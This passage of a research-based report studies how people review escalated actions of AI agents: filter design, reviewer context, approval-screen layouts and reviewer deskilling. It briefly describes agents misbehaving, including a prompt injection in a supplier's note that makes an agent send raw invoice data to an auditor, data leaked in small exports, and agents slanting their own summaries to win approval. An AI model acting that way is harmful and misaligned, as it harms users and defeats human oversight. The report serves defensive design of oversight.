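Researchers who study driving face a similar problem with self-driving cars that may ask the driver to take over. The driver can do other things until then, as long as they can respond to the request. How quickly they put their hands on the wheel is a poor measure of how quickly they understand the traffic around them, just as the time a reviewer takes to click "approve" is a poor measure of whether they understood the case.

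Even the effect of milder automation on drivers is uncertain. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe some studies that found drivers of partly automated cars look away from the road much more, and others that did not. Takeover times from driving would be a poor guide to case review anyway, because a driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen, while a reviewer can see the history of an agent's work only if someone has recorded and displayed it.

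Catching up may take far longer than deciding. In Yan's experiment, people spent about 12 seconds on each request in the selective queue. If each of the 60 cases in the strict queue needed the 15 minutes that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves, one day's cases would take 15 hours. Few coding actions need anything like that, but the cost depends heavily on how the cases are distributed. Let $S$ be the number of separate pieces of work in the queue, $b$ the time needed to catch up on each, $n$ the number of cases and $c$ the time needed to decide each one. The total time is

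$$T = S\,b + n\,c.$$

Suppose catching up on a session takes five minutes and deciding a case takes one. If the 60 cases come from 40 coding sessions, the reviewer needs 4 hours and 20 minutes. If they come from five sessions, the reviewer needs only 1 hour and 25 minutes, assuming they remember each session from one case to the next. An organisation could save a lot of time by sending all the cases from one session to the same person. If it assigns each case to whoever is free, several reviewers may have to learn the same history, or they may all decide their cases without knowing it.

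Following the work from the start also has drawbacks. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A reviewer who follows every step of an agent's work loses most of the time the agent was meant to save.

### A reviewer who was never in the loop

The classic studies only partly match selective escalation, and the differences make a reviewer's job easier in some ways and harder in others. Reviewers usually have an easier task than operators. In the 2014 meta-analysis, people had to resume the task by hand after a complete breakdown, while a reviewer only has to say yes or no. The agent normally stops while it waits, so a slow answer delays the work but doesn't cause a crash.

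However, operators in these studies had usually been present while the automation worked. They knew what the task was for and had a chance to see what happened before the failure. A member of a central review team may know nothing about a project until one of its cases appears. A developer who approves requests from their own agent is in between, since they chose the task and may have read the plan, even if they missed the last fifty steps.

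Reviewers who do not follow the work most obviously lose the history of the case. Mitchell and colleagues point out that judging a single request can require knowing the agent's goals, plan, past actions and progress, and they argue that current interfaces don't support this. A reviewer who lacks the history can sometimes look it up, but extra time does not help if there is no record to consult. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that very large codebases are too big for an agent or a reviewer to examine in full, so reviewers depend on the surrounding system to keep a record of what they will need.

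Reviewers also lose their sense of what is normal. In the running example, the agent performs 980 harmless actions a day, and the reviewer of the strict queue sees only the 45 that looked risky enough to escalate. One case in four in this queue is dangerous, compared with one in fifty across all the agent's work, so someone who sees only escalated cases might think the agent reckless. They might also miss departures from its routine. If the agent has always made a backup before deleting anything and today it hasn't, only someone who knows the habit will worry. The broad filter shows the reviewer 381 of the harmless actions, which should give a better picture, although the filter selected these too.

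Some harm only becomes visible across several cases. An agent could leak a customer database in ten small exports, each of which looks like an ordinary report. If the filter escalates each export independently and at the same rate as harmless actions, the reviewer of the strict queue has a 38% chance of seeing at least one. But a single export reveals nothing, and the chance of seeing two or more is only 7%. With the broad filter, the chance of seeing two or more is 95%. The reviewer would then have an opportunity to connect the exports, though they might still miss the link, since the exports could be hours and a hundred cases apart.

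Such patterns are harder to see in systems of several agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that failures can emerge from interactions between agents, and that when the agents belong to different organisations, these failures may be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. This implies that a reviewer of one agent's requests could judge each of them sensibly and still miss a problem between two agents, though the report isn't about escalation queues.

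These losses follow from how a filter selects cases. How much harm they do is largely unknown, because no published experiment seems to compare people who have followed an agent's work with people called in late to judge the same cases. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues that describes developers as "cognitively distant from the code they must review", and say this makes even simple problems hard to find and fix. But they give no measure of how much the developers had understood.

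In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the escalated actions blocked slightly less of the overreach than people who saw everything, and lost context might explain some of the gap. But the hidden actions were eight harmless steps in a short simulated day, so hiding them removed little context. A long coding session, in which early steps determine whether later ones are safe, would be a much harder test.

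### When the case is self-contained

Reviewers can judge many escalated cases without any history. The people in Bondi and colleagues' study could decide whether a photograph contained an animal by looking at it, and nothing the camera had recorded earlier would normally change the answer. A command to delete everything on a developer's computer is also easy to judge, because hardly any history would make it acceptable. Players of the browser game caught most of the obviously destructive commands, although they had only the game's brief account of what the agent had been doing.

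A case is self-contained if no plausible history would change the right answer. The request to delete `old_data` isn't, since the same words could describe routine tidying or the loss of a company's records. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 requests that look exactly like this one, and 20 of them would destroy the only copy of something important. Without the history, the reviewer can't tell them apart. Approving them all would allow 20 harmful deletions, and refusing them all would mean 80 needless refusals. Refusing them all is better if a harmful deletion is more than four times as bad as a needless refusal, but neither policy is good, and reading the requests more carefully wouldn't improve either.

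If most of an organisation's escalated cases are self-contained, it can give them to people who know nothing else about the work, and fatigue is the greater concern. But when the answer often depends on earlier steps, reviewers who don't learn what those steps were will make bad decisions, even with a short queue of accurate escalations.

Reviewers can miss a harmful request even when the history is on the screen. In the browser game, most players approved `npm run analyze` even though the agent's history, just above the request, showed the harmful script. Some were probably rushing because the game was timed. Others may have seen the script without connecting it to the harmless-looking command below, which in Endsley's terms is a failure of understanding, not of perception.

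## What to show with an escalated case

People can judge the same case differently depending on what is shown with it. Even a notice that an AI has declined to decide can change their judgement. The notice made people more accurate in one experiment, but in another, clinicians who saw it missed more of the treatments patients needed.

### Being told that the AI deferred

In the earlier experiment, Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 wildlife photographs that their AI had deferred and asked whether each one contained an animal. Each person saw 20 photographs with only the AI's prediction, 20 with only a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with both, and 20 with neither.

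People were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred, and 58.4% when told nothing about the AI. Guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers suspect that people took the deferral as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but had no timing data to check this.

By contrast, showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, combining results with and without the deferral notice. This is an example of anchoring, in which a suggestion pulls people's answers towards it. Seeing the prediction raised agreement with the AI by 11.6 percentage points when people were unsure of their answers and by 4.5 points when they were confident.

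The researchers chose the photographs so that half of the predictions would be wrong. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The effects were unequal because the photographs that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so they had little to gain, but they were often unsure when it was wrong, so it could mislead more of them.

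An organisation can use this kind of result to decide whether to show a prediction. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of the escalated cases, showing its prediction changes accuracy by

$$5.1a - 8.7(1-a)$$

percentage points, which is positive only if $a$ is above 63%. Bondi and colleagues' system was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred, so its predictions would have cost people about 0.7 points in normal use. The break-even point will differ elsewhere. It may even have been too high for this task, because nine of the ten practice predictions were correct and participants may have learned to trust the AI too much.

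### When the AI withholds only some answers

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested deferral on a harder task. They gave 259 clinicians case descriptions based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each condition has its own treatment.

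Every clinician judged three cases without AI, then six more with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of the scores likely to mislead them, and still saw the rest. The main results cover only the conditions on which the AI was usually wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
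|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions undid only part of the harm they clearly did. Clinicians stopped giving the extra unneeded treatments, but they missed as many needed ones as the clinicians who saw the wrong predictions. The difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. That rise contradicts the usual assumption that people decide deferred cases as they would without AI.

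The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians' habits might have changed during the survey. But if clinicians had drifted towards treating less, they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than at the start, and they didn't. The experiment also used a better filter than any real system could have, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold.

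Clinicians who had used a decision support tool at work seemed to cope better with deferral. Their rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher under deferral than without AI, while the other clinicians' rate was 13 points higher. This suggests that practice or training might help, but the evidence is weak because the researchers did not test the difference statistically, and the 78 clinicians who had used a tool were also older and more likely to be physicians.

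Deferral may have helped in one study and caused missed treatments in the other for several reasons. In the wildlife task, the AI deferred on the only question, whereas the clinicians saw a deferral on one condition next to scores for the others and may have taken it to mean that the patient didn't have that condition. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with scores came to mind more easily. The comparisons also differed. Bondi and colleagues compared photographs with and without a notice during an AI-assisted task, while the clinicians' baseline came from before they had seen the AI. Bondi and colleagues' main results are also for overall accuracy, which can hide a shift from one kind of error to another.

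Approval screens for AI agents could easily recreate the clinicians' situation. Suppose a screen has ticks beside "no passwords" and "no network access" but nothing beside "deletes data". A reviewer may take the blank to mean that the action doesn't delete data. Writing "not checked" there is sensible but may not be enough. The clinicians had to confirm that a deferred condition might or might not be present before they could continue, and they still missed more treatments.

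### The reason for escalation and the AI's opinion

A general notice that a case needs review gives the reviewer little idea of what to look for. The case may have been escalated because a fixed rule requires approval for every deletion, or because a model suspects that the agent is leaking data. A reviewer who knows the reason can start in the right place. Showing the reason is a reasonable design choice, but it has no direct support because neither experiment compared specific reasons with a general notice.

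Some filters would need changes to supply a reason. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent that browses the web and runs code, includes the instructions for a model that decides which actions need approval. The model assesses whether an action is irreversible or harmful given the agent's history, but must output only "YES" or "NO". A designer could change the instructions to require a one-sentence explanation as well.

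The reason given for escalating a case can also act as a recommendation. "High risk" pushes a reviewer towards refusing, and "probably routine" towards approving. A factual reason such as "this command deletes records from a live database" is less likely to bias the reviewer.

The wildlife results support hiding the AI's opinion when it escalates a case because it is unsure. This is harder with permission requests, because an agent that asks to delete something has already revealed what it wants to do. But the organisation can still hide an automated checker's verdict until the reviewer has answered.

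Asking for the reviewer's judgement first should reduce anchoring, and it records what they thought before they saw the AI's assessment. It should help most when people are unsure, which is when they followed the AI most often. None of the experiments described here tested this approach. The clinicians had to rate every condition, including those on which the AI had deferred, but they saw the AI's other scores first. Requiring an answer to every question is therefore not enough if reviewers can already see the AI's other assessments.

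### History, summaries and raw evidence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what to show with an agent's request. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so a reviewer needs the task history to see the problem.

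Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full history added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

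The last display quoted the user's restriction and listed the exact transfer. It also stated that the attachment came from raw invoice data and linked to the recorded steps that showed this. It did not label the request a violation, so the reviewer still had to decide whether the transfer broke the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of reorganising those facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the organised display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain history, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the history from that of the user's instructions, because both first appeared in the third display.

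With each of the two fullest displays, people still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a link across several steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress a long chain of steps too much, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better.

A clear summary can also make people too confident. In the second of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays, but the participants' explanations support it. Many said they had accepted a wrong answer because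 the agent's process looked reasonable.

For the final study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the agent's log and screenshots. Participants who spotted a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with this display and 271 with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log, too small a difference to mean much in a study of this size. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display (an average of 4.8 out of 7) than with the log (3.6).

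The ticks on the list may explain some of that confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's log recorded it as met, so a reviewer would see a green tick even where the log was wrong. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by building their summary from a separate record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account.

A separate record can still be incomplete. In a test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked six as "unknown". When part of the record was missing, it flagged only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. A display should therefore state what the software couldn't establish and let the reviewer open the original files and commands. However, several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study overlooked screenshots when a claim had more than one, so the display should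 show the most important piece of evidence without a click.

Showing reviewers comparable normal cases could restore some of the sense of routine they lose when they see only escalated actions. A reviewer may not know whether 4,000 deletions is a lot, but will after seeing that the last three clean-ups deleted about 40 records each. There seems to be no published test of this idea. Software should choose the comparisons by a fixed rule, such as the three most recent, because an agent that chose its own could make almost anything look normal.

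### Evidence from hospital handovers

Hospitals have tested a standard format, called I-PASS, for passing on context when one doctor takes over from another at the end of a shift. The new doctor may be responsible for many patients they have never met. For each patient, the departing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what needs to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to deal with it. The new doctor then repeats the main points back.

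*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) covers the use of I-PASS by trainee doctors at nine hospitals. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions and preventable harm fell by 30%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Handoff program can reduce medical errors 23%, study finds*. The programme had no negative effect on workflow. But the researchers compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements over that period might have contributed. The hospitals had also introduced training, observation of handovers and a campaign to keep the programme going, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the I-PASS format.

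Later evidence on whether the I-PASS handover format benefits patients is mixed. At 32 hospitals, major harmful events linked to handovers fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per person-year, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). Those figures come from trainees' own reports, and only 58.6% responded. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handovers and found that eight of nine targeted elements had improved after 18 months, but it found no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions.

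Staff also have to keep using the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96%. Escalation software can go further and block any case with an empty field, though it can't ensure that the contents are useful.

Handover is probably easier than case review. The doctors share a profession and can ask each other questions. The receiving doctor takes over the patient's care and has hours to act on what they learn, while a reviewer makes one decision and moves on. The outgoing doctor normally has no reason to mislead anyone, but an agent following hidden instructions may give a false account. I-PASS is therefore decent evidence for using a fixed format, but not for letting the agent fill it in unchecked.

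### A database request

Approval prompts often show a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of 290 reported problems with agents and files.

In an invented example, a shop's owner has placed some test orders while trying out a new checkout page, and asks an agent to delete them. The agent then requests permission with this prompt:

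> Run this database command?
>
> `DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id IS NULL;`
>
> Yes / No

A reviewer who knows databases can tell that the command deletes every order without a customer number, but not whether those orders are the test orders.

The same request could instead look like this:

| Part of the display | Contents |
|---|---|
| Question | Are all 4,312 of these orders test orders? |
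| Task, in the owner's words | "Delete the test orders I made last week." |
| Command | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id IS NULL;` on the live sales database |
| Reason for escalation | A rule requires approval for deletions from this database. |
| Affected data | 4,312 orders, dated from March 2021 to today |
| Reversibility | The command has no undo. Restoring last night's backup would erase today's sales. |
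| Preceding steps | The agent opened five of last week's test orders, found no customer number in any of them, and wrote the command. |
| Earlier clean-ups | The last three deleted 35, 41 and 52 orders. |
| Not checked | Whether real orders can also lack a customer number |
| Evidence | Twenty of the 4,312 orders, chosen at random, and the full log |
| Answers | Approve / Refuse / Change the command / Ask the agent to investigate |

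The reviewer can now see that something is wrong, because the owner can't have made 4,312 test orders last week if some date from 2021. Opening a few of the sample orders might reveal that customers who check out as guests don't get a customer number. The agent had correctly found that the test orders had no customer number, but wrongly assumed that all orders without one were tests.

The preceding steps alone might have made the request more convincing, because the agent's process looks sensible until the reviewer sees the count. The software should query the database for that count rather than rely on the agent, which may report about 40 test orders because it thinks that is how many it found. If the query fails, the display should show the count as unknown.

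The question points the reviewer to the assumption the decision depends on, but it could also narrow their view too much. A reviewer who confirms that the orders are all tests might not notice that the agent has connected to the wrong shop's database. A good display therefore keeps the exact command and its target near the question. The question should come from the software or a fixed template, because an agent could choose one that is easy to say yes to.

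*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends several of these parts. It advises showing a plain description of the action, whether it can be reversed, the reason for it and the steps before it. It adds that reviewers should be able to modify the action, and that the agent should stay paused if nobody answers. Nobody seems to have tested this exact combination. Hossain and colleagues' experiment is the closest evidence that it would help.

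### What the extra reading costs

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about twice as long with the organised display as with the short description. Applying their results to the running example gives a rough idea of what reviewers gain from the extra time.

| | Reading time per day | Dangerous actions that get through | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter, short description | 16 min | 13.3 | 3.8 |
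| Strict filter, organised display | 33 min | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Broad filter, short description | 109 min | 11.5 | 31.8 |
| Broad filter, organised display | 221 min | 5.6 | 54.0 |

The table treats the median time as typical and counts filter misses as well as reviewer misses. It suggests that improving the display can be a better use of time than escalating more cases. The strict filter with the organised display lets fewer dangerous actions through than the broad filter with the short description, and the reviewer spends less than a third as long reading. The broad filter with the organised display lets the fewest through, but it takes up nearly half of the reviewer's eight-hour day and refuses far more harmless work.

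These estimates probably favour the broad filter because they assume that reviewers miss the same share of dangerous actions in both queues. The research on rare targets and tired reviewers suggests that they would miss more in the longer one. Also, half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe. People who see one unsafe request in a hundred may stop reading the fuller display, just as they stop reading the short one.

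A better layout can help reviewers find information faster and more accurately. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight people answered questions about what agents had done. They averaged 90 seconds per question with a redesigned display and 145 with an existing one, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Reviewers also have to find facts like these, though the experiment didn't test decisions about whether to approve something.

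An organisation can also save time by showing only a short description when a case is self-contained. For the deletion of unnumbered orders, the first screen needs to show the count, the dates and the owner's instruction, with a link to the full log.

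## How to keep reviewers skilled

A good display helps only a reviewer who can judge what it shows. A reviewer who knows nothing about online shops could read every line about the 4,312 orders and still approve the deletion.

An expert may lose this kind of judgement because the AI now does most of the work, and a newcomer may never acquire it. Reviewers may also keep their skill but change their idea of what counts as dangerous, because an escalation queue shows them an unusual mix of cases. Practice should help an expert who has lost skill, but a newcomer needs teaching first. More time on the same queue won't correct a standard that the queue has shifted.

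### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI ran only on some days, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it.

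In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At their old rate, they would have found growths in about 39 more of those patients. The doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average. When they used the AI, they found growths in 25.3% of patients, although the difference from the original rate was not statistically significant.

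The study is observational. The centres used AI on randomly chosen days, but the main comparison is between two successive periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection.

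The mix of patients may also have changed. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result, but the records listed no reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of cases, so a change is hard to rule out. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high by chance.

Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker may search less thoroughly when the AI is off, while still knowing how to search. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe another possibility, "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise the automated part of a task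 less and give more attention to the rest. They consider this safe only if the institution preserves the skills people need when the AI fails.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway that found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Given the statistical uncertainty, the rate afterwards could have fallen to about 23%, a relative drop nearly as large as the one in Poland.

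Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to reviewers of escalated cases, who keep working with AI. The Norwegian AI also made no detectable difference to the experienced doctors' results while it was on, so perhaps they paid it little attention and did not come to depend on it.

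But the timing can't explain a third result. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre in Japan that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and found that detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues object that three years is long enough for doctors to improve through experience, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI. Budzyń and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials to test whether the effect is general.

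### What pilots kept and lost

Research on pilots gives a better idea of which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows a pilot what control movements to make, turned off. When the pilots flew an arrival this way, they went off course on one of 48 assignments and strayed more than 300 feet from the right altitude on five of 48.

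The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks. All 16 had learned to navigate without a flight computer, but none still practised it. When they had to do it, they missed five of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Errors that large suggest they had lost track of what to do next rather than flown imprecisely. They also struggled to recognise failed instruments when the researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings.

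The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered during automated flight. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they actively supervise the automation.

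The experiment tested 16 pilots and had no earlier test of the same people, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. Its results do agree with a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

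Case review consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking that faded. Reviewers also have less opportunity to supervise actively, because a pilot can check the flight computer throughout a flight, while a reviewer never sees the actions that the filter didn't escalate. But neither the pilots nor the doctors were reviewing escalated cases, so their results can suggest what happens to reviewers over months or years, but not how much skill reviewers lose or how fast.

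### Newcomers who learn beside an AI

Seven of the doctors in the Norwegian trial were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found larger polyps in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards, so they appear to have kept more than half of the gain.

The AI improved the doctors' results but probably taught them little that they could use without it. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the final phase, so the stronger doctors counted for more in the group's rate. That rate would have been 35.8% even if every doctor had gone back to their own original rate. Pedersen and colleagues also found no lasting change when they used a statistical model that allows for differences between doctors.

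In the Japanese study, doctors with low initial detection rates did better with AI, but their performance without it did not change significantly. Doctors with high initial rates kept improving both with and without AI. So the doctors with the most to learn seem to have carried over the least to their work without AI, though the study did not assign doctors to use AI at random.

It's harder to say whether AI prevented anyone from learning. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors' first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so one might expect them to have improved anyway. Relying on AI may have held them back, or they may have already levelled off, as trainees did after about 300 colonoscopies in a study that Pedersen and colleagues cite. To find out, the trial would have needed a second group of inexperienced doctors who never used AI.

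Escalation also makes the job harder to learn, because people usually learn on easy cases and the filter removes those before they reach a reviewer. New reviewers on the strict queue start with the 6% of actions that looked riskiest, so they have to recognise a dangerous database change before they have seen many ordinary ones.

Experienced people can still be new to a task. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a skilled software developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. An organisation that selects reviewers by years of experience may overlook this, so it should ask whether they have done the kind of work the agent is doing.

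### Standards that move with the queue

A reviewer's skill can stay the same while their standard changes. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a series of dots and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, as threatening faces and unethical research proposals became rarer, people began to see neutral faces as threatening and harmless proposals as unethical. The shift happened even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

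An escalation queue does the opposite, by making dangerous cases more common than they are in the agent's work as a whole. If the effect also works in reverse, reviewers will count fewer requests as dangerous. A request to delete 500 customer records would stand out among routine edits, but it may look mild next to several requests to wipe whole databases, and the reviewer may approve it.

The effect could also mislead an organisation whose agent is improving. As dangerous requests became rarer, reviewers would start refusing requests they used to approve. The refusal rate might then barely change, and managers could conclude that the agent was no safer than before.

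This effect and the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, can both be true because they involve different tasks. The hard part of screening luggage is finding the weapon, which is easy to recognize once found. In Levari and colleagues' experiments, nothing was hidden, and the hard part was deciding where blue ends and purple begins. Reviewers of agents' actions have to find hidden dangers and also judge borderline cases. The strict queue, in which one case in four is dangerous, may make them better at finding a harmful command buried in a script but more lenient about borderline requests.

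Since warnings and payment didn't prevent the shift, reminding reviewers to be consistent probably won't either. It may help more to give them fixed points of comparison, such as a dozen borderline cases with agreed answers that they reread each week. Any change to the filter is also a good time to reread them, because it can change the mix of cases suddenly. Replacing the broad filter with the strict one, for example, would at once raise the share of dangerous cases in the queue from about 5% to 25%.

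### When a difficult queue builds skill

A queue full of difficult cases could also make reviewers better. A reviewer in the running example would see about one dangerous case a day in 60 randomly chosen actions, but sees 15 a day in the strict queue. The queue's 45 false alarms are instructive too, because they looked dangerous enough for the filter to flag but were safe.

But people can learn from these cases only if they find out whether they were right, as English mammogram readers do. For both approvals and refusals, a reviewer of AI actions would need to learn the right answer and the clue that should have settled it, soon enough to remember the case. Seeing the request again with the overlooked line marked is much more useful than being told "You approved a harmful deletion in March."

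Most queues don't provide this. When a reviewer refuses an action, it never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm. When they approve a harmful one, people may not notice the damage until weeks later, and whoever repairs it may not know who approved the action. Suppose a reviewer of the strict queue catches 12 of the 15 dangerous actions and refuses nine of the 45 harmless ones. They make 12 mistakes a day, but normally only the three harmful approvals can come to light.

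Such feedback is scarce and one-sided, because reviewers can learn from it only that they should have refused more. Someone who learns from it will become stricter without getting better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones. To correct this, the organisation could run some refused actions on a disposable copy of the system and show the reviewer what happened. Where that isn't possible, a specialist could judge a sample of the refusals, although specialists may disagree about borderline cases.

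### Unassisted work and rotation

The most commonly proposed remedy for deskilling is regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and tracking performance with and without AI separately. In another letter in the same exchange, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend such sessions for trainees. Neither letter reports a test of these proposals.

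The colonoscopy studies are a rough test of this remedy, and their results conflict. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, and detection fell in those procedures. If the fall was real, frequent unassisted work did not prevent it. In Japan, where half of the rooms had no AI, detection without it held steady. Neither study compared doctors who had unassisted sessions with doctors who had none, so the remedy may still help. But an organisation shouldn't assume that switching the AI off now and then will be enough, particularly if nobody checks how people do without it.

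What people practise probably matters more than how often the AI is off. The pilots kept their hand-flying skills with little practice, but their navigation and fault-finding skills faded. A developer who reviews database changes should therefore spend the time without the AI designing a change and working out what could go wrong with it, rather than typing commands by hand, which is the skill least likely to fade.

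Aviation rules offer a model for how often reviewers should practise. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but the limit is six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thinking. An organisation could similarly require reviewers to have done each kind of work themselves within a set period, with the shortest periods for the most complex work. It can't work out the right periods for case review from the aviation rules, so it would have to start with a guess and adjust it as reviewers' results came in.

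Mitchell and colleagues also call for organisations to preserve overseers' knowledge of the field and to rotate overseers, mainly to protect their attention. In a central review team, each person could spend one week in eight working on a project that uses the agent. The team would lose an eighth of its reviewing time, but its members would see how the work normally unfolds, including the steps the filter never escalates. Like the letter writers, Mitchell and colleagues argue for their remedies but don't test them.

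### The cost of ordinary cases

A cheaper way to show reviewers normal work is to add ordinary cases, which the filter didn't escalate, to their queue. (The same cases can help to check the filter.) If ordinary cases make up a share $s$ of what a reviewer reads, and the number of escalated cases stays the same, their workload grows by

$$\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

A share of 20% therefore means 25% more work, so a team of four would need a fifth person. For one reviewer with the strict filter's 60 cases, at two minutes per case, the costs look like this:

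| Share of ordinary cases | Ordinary cases per day | Extra time per day | Dangerous cases in the mixed queue | Escalated dangers missed if the reviewer tires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 25% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 min | 22% | 0.7 |
| 20% | 15 | 30 min | 20% | 1.3 |
| 33% | 30 | 1 h | 17% | 2.7 |
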